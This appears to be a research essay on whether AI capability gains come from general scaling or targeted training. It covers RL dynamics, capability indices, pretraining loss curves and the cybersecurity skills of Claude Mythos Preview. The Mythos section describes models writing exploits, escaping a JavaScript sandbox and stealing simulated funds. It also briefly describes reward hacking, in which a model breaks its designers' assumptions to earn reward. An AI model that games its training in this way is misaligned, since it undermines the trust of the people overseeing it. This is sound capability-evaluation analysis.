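Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each failure is −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is most likely to happen with problems just beyond the model's ability.

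To get around this, Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RL alone.

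Cai and colleagues confirm the finding about ordinary RL and show that a very small amount of outside help can change it. This makes it harder to establish where a skill came from. A developer might add a few dozen expert solutions to a huge training run and consider them a minor detail, even though the RL would have had no successes to reward without them.

Models may not need outside solutions to learn to solve new problems. Cai and colleagues cite another study in which longer, carefully controlled RL did expand the range of problems a model could solve. Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles are a clear example, because partial credit was enough to get RL started. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that scores for its model MAI-Thinking-1 kept rising through long RL runs without distillation from other companies' models. The gains were log-linear, meaning that each doubling of training added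 about the same number of points. But rising scores alone are not enough to tell whether a model is solving new problems or solving old ones more reliably.

The original claim therefore seems too strong as a general limit on RL, but it describes short runs on small models well. If a model can already solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, RL may soon make it succeed on the first. Developers can test for this existing ability before RL begins, but the test can miss skills that depend on longer RL or on solutions from outside the model.

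### Transfer from the practised tasks

Broad post-training can produce expert skills only if practice on one kind of task improves performance on others. Yue and colleagues found evidence of this transfer within mathematics, where RL on one collection of problems more than doubled the score on MATH500. But most of the later improvement was specific to the problems in the training set. Between steps 150 and 450, first-attempt success rose from 26% to 43% on the 2,000 training problems, but only from 25% to 28% on unseen problems from the same collection.

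This is a reason to train on a wide range of tasks, because a model that constantly sees new problems cannot gain much from improving on particular ones. It could also be why Moonshot used hundreds of domains, though that choice also suggests the company did not expect training in mathematics and code to improve performance in every other field. The hacking score is the best evidence here of transfer between fields, from general coding and other tasks to writing exploits. Because those fields are closely related, the result is little help in predicting whether practice in programming would improve a model's legal advice or its plans for a laboratory experiment.

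Specialised training can also make up for a model's smaller size on routine work. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest, describes a Microsoft security system in which a specialised model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, handles 90% of the scanning for flaws. The most complex 10% goes to GPT-5.4, a more expensive general-purpose model. Microsoft may have split the work this way mainly to save money, but it presumably would not pay for the general model if the specialised one did equally well on the hard cases.

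### Better data and better models

Developers make choices about pretraining data even when they have no particular skill in mind. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much these choices matter. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They then trained small models with different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare the models by loss because the training texts differed, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests.

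Better data brought a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency, so a model trained on the 2025 text would need a twelfth of the compute to match one trained on the 2019 text. Better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they would give about a 44-fold gain.

Patel and Han warn that these ratios may not hold for large models. A small model benefits more from careful data selection because it has little capacity. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and may do worse if aggressive filtering forces it to repeat the same documents many times. The efficiency figure also does not capture the fact that better model designs made larger training runs possible.

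Whether better data counts as general scaling depends on how developers choose it. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, which is a general sign of quality. A modern collection may use a classifier trained to predict which documents will improve a model's performance on a measure the developer chooses. If that measure is a school science exam, the classifier will tend to keep text that resembles science lessons, and the model will improve most on questions like those in the exam. Choosing data this way is partly targeted training, even if the developer writes no practice questions.

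O'Brien and colleagues used a similar tool to remove text on one subject, and the models lost that knowledge while their other scores held up. A developer who favours text on a subject should likewise be able to increase a model's knowledge of it. To find out how broadly better data improves a model, researchers would need to test it in fields that played no part in choosing the text. Patel and Han's average over ten tests is too coarse to show this.

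### Skills that depend on specialised knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, but less well for tendencies such as producing toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Moonshot's result suggests that skills vary in the same way. An uncommon fact about a virus may appear in only a few papers, and nothing else in the training text can replace them. But writing an exploit draws on reading code, finding errors and trying again after a failure, which a model also practises in ordinary programming.

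A task's subject alone does not determine whether it requires specialised knowledge or general reasoning. Attacking an obscure industrial controller may depend on details found in a single manual, while planning a biology experiment can depend mostly on general reasoning once the model has the relevant papers. The two removal experiments also used very different tests. The biology models had to recall facts, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro received the source code and a hint about the flaw. If Moonshot's test had provided less information, removing the security data might have reduced performance more.

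Evaluators can use this difference to find out what a model lacks. If it fails a task but succeeds when given the relevant reference material, it was missing knowledge, and a search tool may be enough to get it across the threshold. If it succeeds only once in several hundred attempts, it lacks reliability, which RL on related tasks could improve quickly. A model that fails every time, even with the reference material, probably needs better general skills or examples of a method it has not learned, and its threshold is harder to predict.

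## Pretraining loss and general capability across model generations

Developers rarely publish controlled comparisons like Moonshot's, and almost never for the strongest models. Outsiders have to rely on test scores from successive releases and, since November 2026, pretraining loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. These give some idea of how much models improve across all tasks at once, and how much of that improvement comes with a lower loss.

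### One score from many tests

A test is useful for only a few model generations, because older models fail nearly all of it and newer ones saturate it, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. To compare models across several years, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. According to the method notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models and tests share one scale, so a model can get a score from any subset of the tests. Anthropic has its own version, which adds internal tests.

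Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The formula leaves the zero point and the size of a unit open, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to match the ECI.

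Suppose two kinds of task both have a difficulty of 150 but differ in discrimination (the values are invented).

| Model's score | Success rate if a = 0.2 | Success rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2% | 0.005% |
| 140 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 88% | 99% |

To go from 10% to 90% success, a model must gain 4.4/a points, which is 22 points on the first task and 9 on the second. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best ECI score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the gain takes about 16 months on the first task and six on the second. Steady general improvement could therefore take models across a threshold within a release or two if success on the task rises steeply with ECI score.

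Predicting when a model will cross a threshold requires knowing the task's difficulty and discrimination, and nobody can estimate either while every model fails. The model's own score is also uncertain. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro has an ECI of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. On a task with a difficulty of 155 and a discrimination of 0.5, the two ends of that interval correspond to success rates of 15% and 84%.

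ECI points also don't measure ability in equal units. A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares them to IQ points, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of the intervals depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind the test. The ECI can rank models and show roughly how far apart they are, but whether it rises in a straight line depends partly on its formula.

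### How much a single factor explains

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto examined this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using existing results for about 100 public models. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats this for the variation that remains. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

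Within a family of models from one developer, these components rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = k × log C + m

The constants k and m differed between families, since some developers get more from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict performance on harder tasks, with an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. Several skills that earlier papers had called emergent followed such curves, and results from weaker models were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested the first component as an intermediate step in forecasting agents' scores.

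Still, even if one component explains 80% of the variation between models, the standard deviation of the unexplained part is about 45% of the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of 0.2). A model can therefore be much better or worse at one thing than its general score implies. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second component in this remainder that distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which stood out on it. Such a profile probably reflects what the developer chose to work on.

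The first component does not by itself show that general scaling improves all skills together, because a developer with a bigger budget can buy more practice material in mathematics, coding and law as well as more pretraining compute. Its models would then beat a poorer rival's on every test, even if practice in one field did nothing for the others. A related objection, from the forum post on units, is that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. The correlation between tests is therefore consistent with transfer, but it is weaker evidence for transfer than an experiment that changes one kind of training.

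### The speed-up in 2024

Changes in the rate of progress are another clue, because they can be compared with changes in training methods. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Growth in the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came around the time that reasoning models arrived and developers started using more RL.

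In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this more thoroughly on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following months. They repeated this as they added later models.

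On the first three measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The best overall fit used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But Epoch AI warns that, within the same few months, developers used more RL and models began producing reasoning tokens and using more computation on each answer. It is impossible to tell from the curves how much each change contributed.

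Progress on WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The test gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers tried to improve and where a program can check the answers. If reasoning models had improved equally at everything, their progress on WeirdML should have sped up too.

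That would be an important limit on transfer, since WeirdML is a programming test and so close to the tasks developers train models on. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Four measures, one of them an exception, also cannot show how fields such as law or medicine fared, and Epoch AI would like longer-running tests outside mathematics and programming.

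The acceleration was also uneven between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 change was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then overtook the others and set the record scores. The slope of Anthropic's best scores did not change at that time, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Some observers attribute this second change to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests the simpler explanation that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale RL that OpenAI had got a year earlier.

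If that is right, the pace of general capability depended on when each company adopted a particular way of training, as well as on the steady growth in compute they all shared. Part of the 2024 acceleration may also have come from the tests. The ECI and the time horizon both reward success on checkable tasks, so the forum post on units argues that their agreement may reflect a shared measurement flaw and should not count as two independent confirmations.

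### Skills along OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders could compare these scores with release dates and estimates of compute, but not with the loss of the leading companies' models. Pachocki then published OpenAI's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and described what models could do at various points. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The right-hand column below converts each loss into e^(−loss), the typical probability that the model gave to the true next token.

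| Pretraining loss | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful chains of thought | 40% |
| Below 0.80 | Strong cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet reached | 50% to 51% |

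A fluent chatbot and a model that solves open problems differ by only ten percentage points in this column, but the probabilities multiply over a passage. When loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the true text of a 100-token passage becomes about ten billion times more probable (e²³). The loss values still don't explain why a model should start producing new mathematics at 0.76 and not at 0.85 or 0.65.

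Pachocki matched skills to losses after OpenAI had built and tested the models. As Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted at what loss each skill would appear. The expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction, but it doesn't specify a skill, so almost any impressive result would fulfil it. Du and colleagues also found the turning point for exam scores only by training models past it.

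Another reason not to take the table as a list of causes is that the loss curve leaves out whatever models gained by reasoning. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) quotes the statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. The models below 0.80 also received far more RL than GPT-4 did. Because RL needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, a low loss might be necessary for a skill but not enough to produce it. OpenAI could check this by applying the same RL to base models with different losses and testing each for the same skills, but it has published no such comparison.

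Pachocki recognised several of these limits. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) cites two further difficulties from his post: loss has no direct link to tests that anyone could act on, and nobody knows how low it can go. The floor matters for interpreting the curve because, in Arora and Goyal's theory, mistakes depend on the excess loss above it. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove 20% of the excess if the floor were 0.60, but only 8% if it were 0.30.

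In principle, loss and capability can be completely unrelated. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports a real case from the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on one test was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. It seems to have switched between working out an answer and repeating a pattern. A developer who stopped training at the middle checkpoint would have found no sign of the skill.

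### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December 2026 with the company's own loss curve and a comparison between loss and general capability. The Japanese news site oaoage reports the figures, which use Anthropic's version of the ECI, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
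| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Epoch AI's scale. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is wider than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On a task with a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.5, a 22-point gain would raise the success rate from about 0.2% to 99%, crossing a capability threshold with practically no change in loss.

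GPT-4.5, a large model without the reasoning training of o1 and o3, also allows a rough estimate of the effect of pretraining. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was ten points higher. If pretraining caused the whole difference, each 0.01 reduction in loss raised the score by about 3.6 points. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between o3 and GPT-4o would explain less than one point of o3's 22-point lead. The true effect of pretraining may be smaller, because OpenAI had probably also improved its fine-tuning by the time of GPT-4.5. One pair of models is a poor basis for a general rate, but the figures suggest that pretraining and post-training both raised general capability in this period, and that post-training raised it more.

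Kaplan attributes the gains at constant loss to large-scale RL, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article in a Swedish technology publication. On that account, the gains would count mostly as a result of broad post-training. How broad is uncertain, because the tests in such indices contain a lot of mathematics and code, which the RL also rewarded. The index also cannot distinguish new abilities from the greater reliability that Yue and colleagues found in small models after RL.

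To measure the same effect across more models, Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Because the parameters are public, he could compute every model's loss on the same text, all of it written after the models' training data ended, and correct for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted the equation

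ECI = c₀ − c₁ × loss + c₂ × release date

which accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. The coefficient c₂ is the number of points gained per year by models with the same loss. It came to 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvement at fixed loss was about half as fast as improvement overall.

Roughly the other half came with better prediction. The split is more even than in the comparison of GPT-4o and o3, partly because Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models and so leaves out the jump when they first appeared. The trend at fixed loss also includes everything that raised scores without lowering the loss, such as training on stronger models' solutions and practice on the kinds of questions used in the tests. Ivanov thinks the figure may not hold for closed models, or for developers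 who were no longer free to reduce the loss.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the company's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that METR has since given a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

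The first line fits the years it covers poorly. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed. Don't Worry About the Vase notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. The rate of 0.022 a year averages a steep fall and a long plateau, so improvement since February 2026 has been unusually fast compared with the plateau, but perhaps not compared with the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

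Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement, a concern the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that its held-out text is a small sample, which would make each figure less certain. But every model predicts the same text, so much of the error should affect them all alike and cancel when they are compared.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase expressed uncertainty about whether the figures account for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it may split the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If it used 3% fewer, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91. Correcting for this would shift the loss by more than a year's progress at the early rate and make the plateau less flat. The new tokenizer would not explain a change in 2026, however, unless OpenAI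 switched again.

Ord also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that recent models train on more code, so their loss on it could fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov tested this by measuring loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice between them barely affected his result. This makes the extra code a less likely explanation for OpenAI's curve, although Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

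The strongest alternative explanation of these figures is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for about two years, as the LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026). A model internally named Spud followed around March 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could apply all of that research together and use the computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. gw estimates that the base model of GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which left enough time for one more very large training run.

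A simple calculation is compatible with this. If the loss had fallen at a constant rate from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, it would have fallen by about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the early rate and about a quarter of the recent one. On this view, the sharp bend mostly reflects the end of a delay, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Cotra and Denain's fit includes too few months after the bend to test that.

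Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the explanation that OpenAI was catching up. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and says this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat (Techkoll). The companies measured loss on different code, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether the recent models simply used more compute or OpenAI's methods had improved.

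General capability did not speed up with the faster fall, whatever its cause. METR sees no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. Models differ both in how well their base model predicts text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason longer or check their work. Both indices let models use as many tokens as help them, so improvement in either ability raises the score.

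In a hypothetical example, a company's models might gain 14 points on a capability index from better use of output and two from pretraining in 2025, then six from better use of output and ten from pretraining in 2026. The index would rise by 16 points in both years, although the main source of improvement had changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Saturation could also hide a break in the trend, because an index can measure little further improvement once a model gets nearly everything right on the existing tests.

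If METR's explanation is correct, scores should show a break in early 2026 when evaluators hold the number of output tokens fixed, since models could then no longer make up for a weaker base by writing more. If saturation is the cause, the break should appear on harder tests, with or without a limit on output.

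## The cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos Preview

A general index measures how much a model has improved overall, but finding out whether general improvement can be enough to cross a particular threshold requires testing a particular skill. The best documented case is the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other organisations have since tested the model, and it can be compared with eight months of later results.

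### How much the model improved

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit that uses it. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Anthropic had used it to find flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

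According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, sorted into 50 groups, and made five attempts starting from each group. Of these 250 attempts, 72% succeeded. The test left out some of Firefox's defences, so it was easier than attacking the real browser.

Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, whichever group it started from. A model that learns to recognise and exploit those flaws improves on nearly all 250 attempts, so its score rises more than it would on a varied set. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

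Two broader tests came out in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws in widely used software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Some of the flaws probably cannot be exploited. If about 65% can, which is the midpoint of the range the test's designers gave Epoch AI, the success rates on those flaws were 27% and 3%.

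The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and records how far a model gets through 16 stages of an attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack on 21 flaws in at least one of its attempts. No other model on the same harness completed any, and one rival with its own harness completed two. Progress on the earlier stages was more gradual. All the models could trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onwards could make use of them inside the engine's protective sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably take the next step of getting out of the sandbox. A forecaster following the stages could have seen that models were getting closer to that step, but not when one would manage it.

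Whether Mythos Preview crossed a capability threshold depends on the test. It mostly succeeded on the Firefox flaws, where earlier models had mostly failed, but it reached only about half on ExploitBench and still failed most of ExploitGym. A fourth test measures how much money a model could steal from flawed financial programs in a simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The amount had been doubling every 0.7 months across recent Anthropic models, so its lead was equal to less than one month of progress at that rate.

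Some of these flaws are old enough that the training data could include write-ups of them. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published instructions. They therefore also had it search for unreported flaws, and it found a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Memorization cannot explain that result, and it probably explains little of the gap between two Anthropic models that both learned from the public internet.

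*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AISI, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed rose much less, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-protected system.

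### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Language models' hacking skills were already improving fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, estimates that the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, but it is hard to tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time.

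Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, with a method like that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in that skill.

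The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported in the software of 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and companies that search much harder will find more flaws even if the model is no better at finding them.

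In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE argued that much weaker models had the same ability. He gave small open-weight models the relevant code for the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, according to a passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort concluded that skill in security does not rise smoothly with model size, and that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

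The test left out the hardest part of the search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models were told where to look and given hints about what was wrong. In the discussion of *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a reader pointed out that the models had flagged all 18 flawed samples but also 12 of 18 sound ones. At those rates, if only one of a program's 1,000 sections were flawed, a model would flag it along with about 666 sound ones, and someone would have to check them all.

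Fort replied that the small-model test was a toy experiment, and that AISLE's full system had found previously unknown flaws in heavily checked programs, sometimes outdoing Mythos Preview. The full system's results are better evidence that a good system can make up for a weaker model, but they do not show that the small models could have found the flaws without help.

Curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, provides a more natural comparison. Its developers had reportedly run several AI scanners on the code before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. Curl is an extreme case, though, because earlier checks by people and programs had already eliminated most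 of its detectable flaws. Companies that used Mythos Preview on other code reported more benefit, partly because it could write an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw was real.

A large jump in exploiting flaws and an uncertain one in finding them fit the multiplicative account of thresholds. An exploit usually needs a series of steps that all work, whereas a search for flaws needs only one success, and many copies of a model can search different files in parallel.

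### The case for targeted training

A rival explanation is that Anthropic added hacking tasks to the model's reinforcement learning, and that training on them caused most of the jump. Its supporters have no inside knowledge of the training, so they infer it from how well hacking suits reinforcement learning and from the pattern of the model's scores.

Hacking is nearly ideal for RL with automatic rewards, because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than carrying one out, and the supply of free software to practise on is almost unlimited. Anthropic already had the isolated environments and harnesses this needs, since it trained its models on ordinary programming in much the same way. Its safety staff had been testing models for hacking skills for years, and engineers could have turned those tests into practice tasks with little extra work. Anthropic's models were also good enough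 at coding to succeed at hacking tasks occasionally, which RL requires.

Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, a good deal at software engineering, and less in most other areas. More pretraining usually brings modest gains in everything. On this view, Mythos Preview was probably much larger than its predecessors, which explains the modest gains, while RL explains the larger ones. Competition mathematics and agentic programming had shown similarly large gains in 2025, after developers began training models intensively on them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *Claude Mythos #3*, likewise described the model as "tuned to particular things" and noted that it was no better at biology than its predecessor.

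This explanation led to the prediction that open models with similar training would reach Mythos Preview's level of hacking within a year. If Anthropic's advantage was mainly a set of practice tasks, other developers could build their own and would not need a model of the same size.

Hacking is well suited to RL, so Anthropic could have trained for it, but that doesn't show that it did. The pattern of scores is better evidence of targeted training, though percentages from different tests are not directly comparable. A model's score rises most on tests whose difficulty is close to its ability, and hardly at all on tests it had nearly mastered or still finds far too hard. The larger gain in hacking may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of the available exploit tests.

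Another explanation falls between these two. *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, which its author calls informed speculation, proposes that Anthropic used RL on code in general at an unprecedented scale. It draws on Anthropic's descriptions of reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. To do this, the model studies a system, finds an assumption its designers made, and breaks it, which is much the same as writing an exploit. A model could therefore practise something like hacking on ordinary programming tasks by looking for ways around the tests. This would be broad post-training, and it is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the skill followed from better coding.

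### What the companies have disclosed

If Claude Mythos Preview gained its cybersecurity skills by being rewarded for writing exploits, Anthropic misled its readers, because its statement rules out such rewards. The company need not have misled anyone if the skills came from training on defensive security.

Anthropic had deliberately worked on the cybersecurity skills of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published six months before Mythos Preview, the company described the hacking skills of its previous models as byproducts of general development and said it no longer wanted to rely on general progress alone. For Sonnet 4.5, a small team had worked on finding and repairing flaws and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

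The results suggest that this kind of training works. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the hacking challenges in a set called Cybench when given ten tries at each, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released only two months earlier, on many security tasks. Sonnet 4.5 had improved in other ways too, so these gains can't all be attributed to the team's work. Anthropic said it would keep improving defensive skills, and Mythos Preview may well have received similar training.

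The system card does not settle whether the model's cybersecurity skills came from general scaling or targeted training. According to the card, Anthropic pretrained the model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and followed this with "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". The card's section on training does not list the reinforcement learning tasks or say how many of them involved security.

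If Mythos Preview received the same defensive training as Sonnet 4.5, the direct benefit should have been mainly in finding and repairing flaws. But the clearest jump was in exploitation, which Anthropic's team had avoided. This is evidence for transfer, though weaker than it might be, because tests of finding flaws had less room for improvement and Anthropic could have changed its policy on exploitation after October 2025.

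A week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and said that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills, meaning to lower them without harming its other skills. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering and worse than Mythos Preview at hacking. But it was also less capable than Mythos Preview in general, and the announcement included no figures on the experiment's effect.

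OpenAI has been more open about targeted training. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) calls that model the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It scored 77.6% on a set of hacking challenges, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Scores also rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on a test of working in a computer terminal, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on a test of using a desktop computer. Hacking improved no more than these neighbouring skills, so the results show no sign of a special effect from the security training, although scores on different tests are hard to compare.

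GPT-5.5, which followed GPT-5.3-Codex, was not as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview. OpenAI had acknowledged training its models on security and presumably continued to do so, while Anthropic denied training Mythos Preview for exploits. Nobody outside the companies knows how much security practice either model had, so the comparison mainly shows that some direct training does not guarantee the largest gain.

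### Comparing hacking with general capability

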